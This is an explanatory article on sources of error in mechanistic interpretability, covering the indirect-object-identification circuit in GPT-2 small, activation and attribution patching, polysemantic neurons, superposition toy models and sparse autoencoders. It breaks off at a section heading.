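# Polysemantic neurons, saturated gradients and dataset confounds: three sources of error in circuit analysis of neural networks

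## What does a circuit analysis do, and where can it go wrong?

Circuit analysis tries to explain how a neural network produces one particular behaviour. The analyst picks a behaviour that is easy to measure, looks for the internal parts of the network that produce it, and says what each part does. These parts and the connections between them form a circuit. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse engineer trained networks. Developers design only the training process. Training produces the mechanisms inside the network, and in almost all cases nobody knows what they are.

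*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing the network into components, describing what the components do, and testing the descriptions. Each step involves choices, and a bad choice can produce a circuit that looks right but is wrong. Following one analysis from start to end shows how this can happen. Most such work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models, so a short description of their parts comes first.

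### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that encodes the token and its position. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream: a running vector at each position, which every layer reads and adds to. A standard layer has two parts, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its update as

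$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its share. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the final vector is just a sum of everything the layers wrote. That is what makes it sensible to ask how much one part contributed.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention module contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes a query, a key and a value at every position. To update a position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each token up to and including it. These scores are scaled, and the softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then averages the values using these weights, transforms the result and adds it to the stream. The queries and keys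 therefore determine which positions a head reads from, while the values determine what information it moves. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. If one score is much higher than the rest, its weight is close to 1, and a small change in the score barely changes the weight.

The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the output back to the stream. Each entry of the vector between the two matrices is a neuron. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities.

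### A circuit for choosing the right name

The standard example of circuit analysis is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given the prompt "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Jessica". Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, which are fixed sentence frames with slots for names, places and objects.

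An analysis needs a metric, a single number that measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour. Here it is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The average over 100,000 prompts was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Jessica" about 35 times as probable as "Michael". The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of prompts, but this figure compares only the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy for GPT-2 small on the task, 79.7%, plausibly because some third word often outranks both names.

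There is still a good argument for using the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, imagine a head that raises the logits of all names equally. This head would make "Jessica" more probable without helping the model choose between the two people, and subtracting one name's logit from the other's cancels its effect.

Next comes a corrupted prompt, which resembles the clean one but changes the detail under study. Zhang and Nanda replace the second mention of the subject with the other name. In the example this gives "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Jessica gave a drink to", and the right answer becomes "Michael". Everything else stays fixed, so any internal difference between the two runs traces back to that one word. (The Michael and Jessica sentence itself comes from Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024),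 in *AtP*, who put a third name, "Ashley", in that slot and ran the pair on Pythia, another family of models.)

With the pair in hand, the analyst can test a head by activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define as overwriting activations in one run with activations stored from a run on a different input. The literature also calls it causal tracing or interchange intervention. Take head 9.9, the head numbered 9 in layer 9, counting from zero. The analyst runs the corrupted prompt and stores the head's output, then runs the clean prompt and records the metric. A third pass runs the clean prompt again, with the stored output in place of the head's own, and lets all later layers recompute. The effect of the component $c$ is the metric after the intervention minus the metric before it:

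$$I(c) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid c \leftarrow c(x_{\text{corrupted}})\big) - m\big(x_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run and 2.5 after patching. The effect is −1.0, which means the head was helping the model choose "Jessica". A positive effect would mean the head was making that choice less likely. An analyst then averages the effect over many prompt pairs.

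Conventions vary between papers, which causes some confusion. Barez and colleagues subtract in the other order, so helpful components get positive scores. Zhang and Nanda patch in the opposite direction, putting clean activations into the corrupted run and measuring how much performance recovers. They also divide by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so 0 usually means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

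Wang and colleagues relied mainly on a finer version called path patching, which swaps a head's output only along chosen routes to later components. This separates a head's direct effect on the logits from whatever it does through other heads. They started at the logits and worked backwards, also checking where each head attended and what it wrote. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, and its core is easy to follow in the example:

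- At the second "Michael", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "Michael" and write a signal that the name is a repeat, along with its position.
- At the final word, "to", S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) pick up that signal and alter the queries of the next group, which then gives less weight to "Michael".
- Name Mover Heads attend to the name that remains, "Jessica", and copy it to the output.

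Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads detect the repetition by a second route. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the logit of the right answer, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Wang and colleagues found the last group unexpectedly. When they disabled all three Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named Backup Name Mover Heads, took over the copying.

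That result makes any patching experiment harder to interpret, because three heads that plainly carried the answer could be removed with little visible effect. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, gives the usual rule that if patching leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information is elsewhere. The rule is a good first guess, but it could miss heads like these.

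The last step is to test faithfulness, which is whether the circuit on its own does what the full model does. Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar and removes the information about who appeared twice. The circuit's average logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the performance.

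### Three choices that let errors in

An analyst first chooses which kind of unit to study. Wang and colleagues looked for their circuit among attention heads and left the MLPs running, although the model could no longer do the task when they disabled every MLP after the first layer. Any unit may respond to several unrelated concepts while the analyst's label names only one of them. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars. Someone who tested it only on pictures of animals would call it a cat neuron. The leading explanation for such polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

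Sharkey and colleagues also point to polysemantic attention heads, so moving from neurons to heads doesn't avoid the problem. The IOI circuit contains a milder case. Researchers knew Induction Heads for continuing repeated sequences (after A B … A, they help predict B). In this circuit, their output points to where "Michael" first occurred, so an analyst who relied on the old description would have got their role wrong.

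Scoring the components is the second step where errors can enter, and the first difficulty is the amount of computation. Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every component. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so a sweep over 500 prompt pairs takes 72,000 patched passes, which is manageable for a model that small. A large model has far more components if each neuron at each token position is patched separately. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion of them in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At a thousand passes a second, patching them all for one prompt pair would take about a month.

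Analysts use attribution patching to estimate every component's effect at once from a gradient, with two forward passes and one backward pass. But a gradient measures only the slope at the current activation, so a component can score near zero where the slope is nearly flat, even though replacing its activation would change the answer. Suppose a head at the word "to" places 0.99 of its attention on "Jessica". A tiny change to its query barely changes that weight, but the query from the corrupted prompt could move the attention to "Michael". Kramár and colleagues recommend checking the highest-scoring components with activation patching, which catches inflated scores but misses important components that scored too low to be checked.

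An analyst can also mistake a pattern shared by the prompts for the concept it accompanies. In every standard IOI prompt, the giver's name appears twice and the receiver's once, so a head that only detects repetition can look like one that tracks who gives and who receives.

Even with the same sentences, the choice of corruption changes which heads patching identifies. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the subject by swapping in the other name, patching whole heads and measuring the logit difference found one of the three Name Mover Heads. When they corrupted the two names in the opening clause instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. They attribute this to each corruption tracing different information through the model. That seems logically right to me, because swapping a component's activations has little effect if they barely differ between the two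 prompts.

### Why a false result can survive

Barez and colleagues describe how success in circuit analysis is usually judged. Researchers define a capability with a dataset of prompts, and a circuit counts as successful if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. The researchers therefore test the circuit on the same prompts they used to find it, or on others from the same templates.

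Wang and colleagues found that faithfulness alone can establish little. They built a naive circuit that left out the Backup and Negative Name Mover Heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while that of their proposed circuit was 0.46 away. Faithfulness alone would therefore have favored the naive circuit, despite its known omissions.

They therefore added a test of completeness, which disables the same heads in the circuit and in the full model and checks that the two still behave alike. The naive circuit clearly failed, because the full model did much better than the circuit when whole groups of heads were disabled. The proposed circuit passed both this version of the test and one that disabled heads at random. But a search for the most damaging combinations found sets of heads for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original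 logit difference, so the proposed circuit was still missing something in the model.

Neither test checks the descriptions of the heads. Both replace activations and measure the logits, so a circuit with the right heads would get the same scores even if every head were labeled wrongly. A sensible story makes this problem worse, because a reader who can follow the steps from "Michael" to "Jessica" has less reason to look for another explanation.

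A regularity in the prompts is just as hard to detect from within the dataset, because the test sentences share it. Wang and colleagues' circuit depends on detecting the repeated name, so they deliberately broke the regularity by writing passages in which both names repeat, such as "Michael and Jessica went to the bar. Jessica had a good day. Michael gave a drink to". The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence repeated "Michael" instead, the model preferred the wrong name 0.4% of the time, so the added length did not cause the errors.

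This result partly supports the circuit, because knowing the mechanism suggested where the model would fail, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such examples without it. The examples also exposed behaviour that their analysis had not covered. The S-Inhibition Heads now attended to the second "Jessica" as well as the second "Michael", which could not happen in the original prompts or in the three-name sentences used for the averages.

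## Why does one neuron respond to several unrelated concepts?

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. Unit 55 of the layer mixed4e, usually written 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on making pictures of what neurons respond to, describes this neuron and suggests that, because such neurons exist, single neurons may be the wrong units for understanding a network.

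An optimiser makes such a picture by starting with random noise and changing the pixels step by step to raise the neuron's activation. The contents of the image are there because they raised the activation, whereas a photo of a cat on a sofa could activate the neuron because of the cat or the sofa. But one run tends to produce one picture, so a neuron with three unrelated triggers could look as if it had only one. The researchers therefore optimised several images together and rewarded differences between them. For 4e:55, the set included cats, foxes and cars.

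*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) rejects the idea that the neuron responds to something cats and cars share, such as two bright round spots side by side. The optimised images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and whiskers would not increase the activation of a neuron that responded only to a shared shape. This argument is fairly strong, but rewarding differences between the optimised images can also introduce details unrelated to the neuron, such as the stray eyes mentioned in *Feature Visualization*. It helps to compare the optimised images with photographs from the dataset, as the researchers did.

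A neuron can respond to very different images without being polysemantic. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron for dog heads in any pose. Earlier layers detect left-facing and right-facing heads separately, and this neuron responds to both. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the broader term "multifaceted" to 2016 work by Nguyen and colleagues, and reserves "polysemantic" for neurons whose features are unrelated. Polysemantic neurons are hard to count because someone has to decide which features are unrelated. Neuroscientists usually call the brain's equivalent of polysemanticity "mixed selectivity".

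### How common are such neurons?

Elhage, Hume and colleagues judged in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that neurons that match one clean feature are rare in large language models. A year later, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to label every neuron in one such model. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), they gave GPT-4 pieces of text along with a neuron's activations and asked for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then predicted the activations from the explanation, and the researchers scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the actual activations.

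GPT-2 XL, the model under study, is the largest version of GPT-2 and has 307,200 neurons. Only 5,203 of them, or 1.7%, received an explanation that captured more than half the variance in their activations. A neuron can get a low score for several reasons besides polysemanticity, so the other 98% aren't necessarily polysemantic.

One reason is that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, as OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement. OpenAI also reported that scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its first attempt. Later systems have improved, and automated descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, a newer open model, scored slightly higher than handwritten ones. The researchers had also asked GPT-4 for short explanations, which made neurons with complicated behaviour harder to describe accurately.

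OpenAI also raised the possibility that a neuron represents a single concept that people have no word for. If a neuron responded to peanuts, shellfish, pollen and wasp stings, the list would look random to someone who had never heard of allergies, even though that one concept explains all four.

A high score doesn't prove that a neuron is monosemantic either. Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest activations account for a very small share of its causal effect, and that inputs causing lower activations are often very different. An explanation based on the strongest examples could therefore be right about those examples but miss most of what the neuron does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 explanations directly and found high error rates even among the most confident ones. Oikarinen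 (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, also reports that many common scoring metrics give the same score after massive changes to the concept labels.

In text, unlike in photographs, a neuron can seem polysemantic because one word has several meanings. For example, a neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about rivers and in sentences about money appears to respond to two concepts, but it may only be detecting the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that neurons like this inflate the usual measures of polysemanticity, and that earlier work hadn't checked whether the inputs shared a word. Something similar can happen with parts of words, because language models split rare words into pieces and unrelated words can share a piece.

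Even a large measured overlap can be hard to interpret. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of GPT-2 neurons with the strongest activations for each class in a dataset. For the two classes of IMDB, a collection of positive and negative film reviews, the selections shared more than 60% of their neurons. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 30%. But a neuron that responds to film reviews in general would appear in both selections without being polysemantic.

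Attention heads are harder to assess because a head's output is a vector and depends on which positions it reads from. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) studied heads in GPT-2 small that spread their attention broadly and depend little on content. The combined output of several such heads is roughly a linear summary of the surrounding text, and it affects later neurons. One neuron in the first layer, for instance, distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The measurement shows that some heads are easier to understand as a group than individually, but it doesn't give a number of concepts per head, so it can't be compared with the GPT-2 XL count.

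### Superposition in a toy network

InceptionV1 contains a suggestive case of superposition, the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. In the layer mixed4c, one neuron cleanly detects cars from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron, but several neurons that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs, also respond to cars. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing can't be due to a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues suggested that sharing frees neurons for other uses and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

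Elhage and colleagues tested this idea in a network whose features they had made up themselves, so that they knew exactly how many there were. Each input is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. Feature $i$ is absent, meaning $x_i = 0$, with probability $S$, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress these $n$ numbers into a smaller number, $m$, and then recover the originals:

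$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the smaller space. The vector $b$ contains the biases, which are constants that training can adjust, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance $I_i$:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

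In one experiment, the network had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 30% less important than the one before. Without the ReLU, the network always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same when the features were always active. As the features became sparser, the network stored more than five by letting their directions overlap. The less important features overlapped first, initially in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions.

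Splitting the loss by the number of active features explains why sparsity has this effect:

$$L = (1-S)^n L_n + \dots + (1-S)S^{n-1}L_1 + S^n L_0$$

Here $L_k$ is the contribution from inputs with exactly $k$ active features. As $S$ approaches 1, inputs with several active features become so rare that almost all the loss comes from $L_1$ and $L_0$. $L_0$ only penalises positive biases, so $L_1$ is the term to examine. When feature $i$ is active alone, the output for another feature $j$ should be zero, but before the ReLU it is $W_j \cdot W_i\, x_i$ plus a bias. If this value is negative, the ReLU sets it to zero and it adds no loss. A negative bias can cancel small positive overlaps in the same way. Without the ReLU, overlaps of either sign cause errors, so a linear network never benefits from storing extra features.

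The smallest example has two features and one dimension. Suppose the features are equally important and each is independently active with probability $p$. The network could use the dimension for one feature and always output the average value of the other. The expected loss is the variance of the neglected feature, $p/3 - p^2/4$. The network could instead store one feature as a positive number and the other as a negative number. There is no error if only one is active. If both are, they partly cancel, and each output is too low by the smaller of the two values, which gives an expected loss of $p^2/3$.

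These losses are equal at $p = 4/7$, so sharing is better when each feature is active less than about 57% of the time. If one feature is a tenth as important as the other, the threshold falls to 16%. This calculation fixes vector lengths at 1 and sets the biases to zero when the features share, so a trained network could have a somewhat different threshold.

The best arrangement therefore changes abruptly, even if the features become sparser gradually. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing. They trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance, and found sharp boundaries between ignoring the extra feature, giving it its own dimension and storing it in superposition.

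### Five features in two dimensions

With five equally important and sufficiently sparse features in two dimensions, the toy network arranges their directions as a regular pentagon, 72° apart. Suppose a neuron lies along the first feature. This position simplifies the arithmetic, but any rotation of the pentagon would work equally well because the network's middle layer has no activation function. If every direction has length 1, the neuron's response to each feature at full strength is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 for the first feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. Applying a ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving a neuron that responds strongly to one feature and weakly to two unrelated ones.

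The damage from this overlap depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others. When one feature is active, the chance that at least one of the other four is also active is $1 - 0.99^4$, or 3.9%. If each is active half the time, the chance is $1 - 0.5^4$, or 94%.

Some of these combinations produce very wrong outputs. Suppose the first and third features are both fully active. They lie 144° apart, so they mostly cancel, and their sum points along the second feature, which lies between them. With all biases at zero, the network outputs 0.19 for each of the two active features and 0.62 for the second feature, which is inactive. Such errors are rare at 1% activity, and the benefit of storing three extra features can easily outweigh them. At 50% activity, the network would make them constantly.

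Even a single active feature causes some interference, because it produces an output of 0.31 for each neighbour. A bias of −0.31 would remove this interference but also reduce every correct output by 0.31. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained had a slight negative bias and longer vectors, which compensated for the reduction.

They also define a measure of how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

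$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature that shares with nothing has a value of 1, and a feature in an opposite pair has 1/2. In the pentagon, the sum in the denominator is 2.5, so each feature has 2/5 of a dimension and the five together use exactly two. When the researchers trained larger networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features clustered at particular fractions, such as 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons.

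Real features occur at different rates, which distorts these regular shapes. In the pentagon, making one feature more frequent pushed the others away from it. When that feature was made much rarer, the pentagon eventually collapsed into two opposite pairs, and the model stopped storing the rare feature. Elhage and colleagues warn that it's very unclear how much of this applies to real networks, and suspect that the neat geometry is partly a quirk of the toy model.

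The pentagon example also assumes that features are independent, but real features often occur together. In the toy network, this makes sharing less advantageous. The opposite seems to hold in sparse autoencoders, networks that analysts train to split activations into cleaner units. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that their units become polysemantic precisely when features often appear together.

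### Other ways a neuron can become polysemantic

Researchers know that the toy network represents five features in two dimensions. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so when one of its neurons responds strongly to one concept and weakly to two others, the cause could be something other than having more features than dimensions.

The features might not line up with the neurons. For example, two neurons can store two features that are at right angles to each other but rotated by 45° from the neurons' axes. Each neuron then responds to both features with a strength of 0.71. The neurons have enough space to store both features without interference, and rotating the axes would separate the features completely. An activation function that acts on each neuron separately creates pressure during training to align features with neurons. This pressure is weaker for sparse features, because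 misalignment causes few errors when the features rarely occur together.

Some evidence suggests that concepts partly align with individual neurons. *Feature Visualization* reported that random directions in InceptionV1 often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do. In GPT-2 small, however, some directions are much easier to explain than neurons. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes an experiment in which Bills and colleagues searched for directions with high explanation scores. The optimised directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for neurons in layer 10. Part of the gap arises because the search selected for high scores. The experiment also doesn't show whether the directions are at right angles, which we would need to know to distinguish simple misalignment from superposition.

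A neuron can also look polysemantic because it represents a combination that the computation needs. One way to multiply two numbers uses the identity

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$$

A network could do this with neurons that approximate the two squares. A neuron that helps compute $(x+y)^2$ would be active when either $x$ or $y$ is large. Even with only these two inputs, an analyst who varied one at a time would conclude that the neuron responds to two unrelated quantities, although it has a single role.

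Other codes identify each item by a pattern across many neurons, without giving each feature its own neuron or direction. Ten neurons that are each on or off can distinguish 1,024 items, and in the simplest such code, each neuron is on for 512 of them. Those 512 items need not have anything else in common, because only the pattern across all ten neurons identifies an item. Mathematicians use similar codes in proofs about what networks can represent, but these often require extremely precise weights that ordinary training probably wouldn't produce. The evidence is better for milder departures from the idea that features are directions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* found that scaling all the activations in a layer of InceptionV1 could change which concepts appeared later in the network, even though scaling a vector leaves its direction unchanged.

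*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) and its preliminary version, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describe how random initial weights can make a neuron respond to unrelated features even when the network has more than enough neurons to give each feature its own. By chance, each feature starts with a slightly stronger connection to one neuron than to the others. Training can amplify that advantage until only that neuron represents the feature. If two unrelated features start with their strongest connection to the same neuron, it may end up representing both.

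They demonstrated this in a toy network similar to the one above, but with at least as many neurons as features. Each input contained only one feature, and they penalized the total size of the activations. Learning a feature increases each of its weights in proportion to the weight's current size, while the penalty reduces all of them by the same amount. Weights above a threshold therefore grow and the rest shrink to zero, until only one nonzero weight remains.

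With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, any two features have a $1/m$ chance of starting with the same neuron, so the expected number of such pairs is roughly $n^2/2m$. In about half of these pairs, the two weights have opposite signs. Both features can then stay, because one makes the neuron positive, the other makes it negative, and the ReLU at the output removes the unwanted value. If the signs match, the features interfere and at least one weight drops to zero. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about $n^2/4m$. For 100 features, this gives about 2.5 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 1,000 and 0.25 in a layer of 10,000. The experiments matched this prediction fairly well.

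Matching the number of neurons to the number of features could in principle remove superposition as a cause of polysemanticity, but accidental sharing remains likely until the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features.

The result depends heavily on the setup. A reader of the preliminary version objected that features never occurred together in training, and predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if they did. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that the effect needed testing. They also note that the activation penalty isn't common in modern networks. The neurons in their toy network can take negative values, which an activation function such as ReLU would set to zero, erasing one of the two features that share a neuron. Features might still share a neuron in other ways,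 for instance if the context always makes clear which one is present.

Random starting weights affect what individual neurons do in language models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared GPT-2 models trained from five different random seeds and found that, across 100 million tokens, only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts that responded to the same inputs. We would expect this if features came to share neurons by chance, but superposition could produce the same result, because a network may have many equally good ways to arrange its features.

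*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the subject, concludes that polysemantic responses alone don't show what causes them. To demonstrate superposition, researchers need to show that feature directions overlap and that a specified decoder can recover the features from the activations. They could establish the stronger claim that the network stores more features than it has dimensions by recovering that many features. A list of neuron labels shows neither overlap nor recovery, so the labels for neuron 4e:55 are evidence that it's polysemantic but not that superposition is the cause.

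### What counts as monosemantic?

In a toy network, researchers can measure how close a neuron is to having one meaning. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) activates each feature on its own, then divides the neuron's strongest response by the sum of its positive responses. The pentagon neuron scores $1/(1 + 0.31 + 0.31)$, or 0.62, far below the paper's threshold of 0.999 for a monosemantic neuron. This measure requires a complete list of features, which researchers don't have for real models, so they use other criteria there.

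*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) argues that these criteria are related but not equivalent. It identifies five in current research:

- The unit responds to a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description in ordinary language captures its behaviour.
- It has a single causal role in the model's computation.
- Nobody can split it into smaller components.

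A unit can easily pass some of these tests and fail others. OpenAI notes in its announcement that a neuron that activates on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or helping to count sentences. Suppose it did both, and different later components used it for each purpose. It would respond to a coherent set of inputs, detect full stops reliably and have a very short description, but have two causal roles.

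The reverse is also possible. Imagine a neuron that responds to commas, the word "and" and opening brackets, but whose only effect is to make a lower-case word more likely to follow. An analyst who looked only at inputs would probably call this neuron polysemantic and the full-stop neuron monosemantic, while one who looked only at effects would do the opposite.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* treats two criteria as essential. The unit must correspond to a single variable that has a causal role in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria either provide inconclusive evidence or describe what makes a unit easy to understand. On this view, the GPT-4 scores for GPT-2 XL are a useful measure of how easily someone can describe a neuron, but they don't establish whether it is monosemantic.

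Recent work still defines monosemanticity mainly by inputs. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) calls a unit monosemantic if its activation reliably corresponds to a specific semantic pattern. Across 40 combinations of datasets, models and sparse autoencoders, it found a correlation of 0.71 between monosemanticity and a measure of unit stability. The full-stop neuron would satisfy this definition despite having two roles, so the result may not extend to causal definitions.

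Under the causal test, 4e:55 could represent a single unnamed variable if every later layer treated cats and car fronts the same way. This seems unlikely, because InceptionV1 has to label cats and cars differently, so later layers presumably combine 4e:55 with other neurons to tell them apart.

The level of detail matters more for the dog-head neuron. It can count as one unit in an explanation of how the network recognises dogs. But if the behaviour under study depends on which way the dog is facing, an analyst would need to separate the left-facing and right-facing cases.

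## What goes wrong in a circuit built from such neurons, and do other units help?

In a circuit diagram, a single weight sets how strongly one neuron drives another. If each neuron responds to five unrelated concepts, that weight stands for 25 possible links, one for each pair of concepts, and they can't be considered individually. Olah and colleagues used this example to explain why polysemantic neurons are a major challenge for circuit analysis.

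Suppose concept $i$ raises the first neuron's activation by $a_i$, and later layers treat the second neuron's activation as evidence for concept $j$ with strength $b_j$. Ignoring the activation function, the link between them has strength

$$\text{link}_{ij} = a_i\, w\, b_j$$

where $w$ is the weight. Changing $w$ scales all 25 links at once. A weight that takes the model from cat faces to fur might also take it from car fronts to fur, and other neurons then have to cancel the unwanted part. An analyst who reads one weight sees the push without the cancellation.

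### How a wrong label can survive an experiment

In a hypothetical network, neuron A responds equally to cats and cars, much like unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1, and neuron B responds only to cats. A later unit detects cars by subtracting B's activation from A's.

| Picture | A | B | Car unit (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If an analyst labels neuron A as a cat neuron, the diagram will show cats as evidence for cars, because A has a positive weight to the car unit.

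A cat has no net effect on the car unit because B cancels A's contribution. Ablating A, which means switching it off or replacing its activation with an average, can still seem to confirm that A carries evidence from cats to cars. Setting A to zero on a cat picture lowers the car unit from 0 to −1. That measurement is correct, but the unit drops because B's contribution is no longer cancelled. On a car picture, the same ablation lowers the unit from 1 to 0, so removing the "cat neuron" stops the network from recognising cars, which a test set of only animals would not reveal.

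Over a set of cat and car pictures, A is always 1, so replacing it with its average changes nothing. The analyst would then leave A out of the circuit and credit B with the whole task.

In real models, the side effects of changing such neurons are harder to predict. In *Probing the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Polysemantic Interventions*, Gong, Lai and Song (2025) found that changing highly polysemantic neurons in two small models shifted the output more than changing less polysemantic ones. However, switching off the most polysemantic neurons had much less effect than amplifying them.

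Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could either "unfold" a network, turning its polysemantic neurons into pure features, or train networks without such neurons. Researchers have since tried both.

### Splitting an activation with a sparse autoencoder

The most popular way of unfolding a network is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that the analyst trains on the activations of a finished model. The model itself doesn't change. Let $x$ be an activation vector, such as the output of an MLP at one token. The encoder turns it into a longer list of numbers:

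$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The function $g$ is traditionally a ReLU, so every entry of $f$ is zero or positive. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small language model, in which $f$ had 64 times as many entries as $x$. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$x = \sum_i f_i\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

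Each $v_i$ is a direction of length 1, and together these directions form the SAE's dictionary. The sum and the constant $b$ give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and the error term $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever it misses. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The second term, the sparsity penalty, pushes the SAE to describe each activation with a few items, in the hope that each will be one of the model's own features. Without the penalty, the SAE could reconstruct $x$ from hundreds of items that might not mean anything individually.

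The pentagon of five features from the toy network shows how an SAE can find the right feature but underestimate its strength. Suppose the dictionary contains exactly those five directions, and the first feature is active at strength 1. If the SAE uses only the first direction, it minimises $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the SAE assigns the feature a strength of 0.9. The missing 0.1 goes into the error term, even though the dictionary is perfect.

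When the first and third features are both fully active, their sum is identical to the second feature at strength 0.62, and the SAE receives only the sum. Representing it correctly, as two features, incurs a penalty of 0.2 × 2, or 0.4, while representing it as the second feature alone incurs a penalty of only 0.12. Training therefore favours the second feature, even though it isn't active. This means a small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the SAE found the right features.

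A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it reads the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so it can stand in for that MLP in a circuit. This makes connections easier to read. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, the effect of an item in the first on an item in the second passes through a nonlinear computation and so changes with the prompt. A transcoder item writes a fixed direction $v_i$ to the residual stream, and an item in a later transcoder reads the stream along its encoder direction $e_j$. The direct connection between them is the dot product $e_j \cdot v_i$, leaving aside rescaling and anything that attention moves between positions.

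If each item had one meaning, each such weight would represent one link instead of 25. But a transcoder learns only to match the MLP's outputs, and it could do so using a different calculation from the MLP's.

### Circuits made of SAE features

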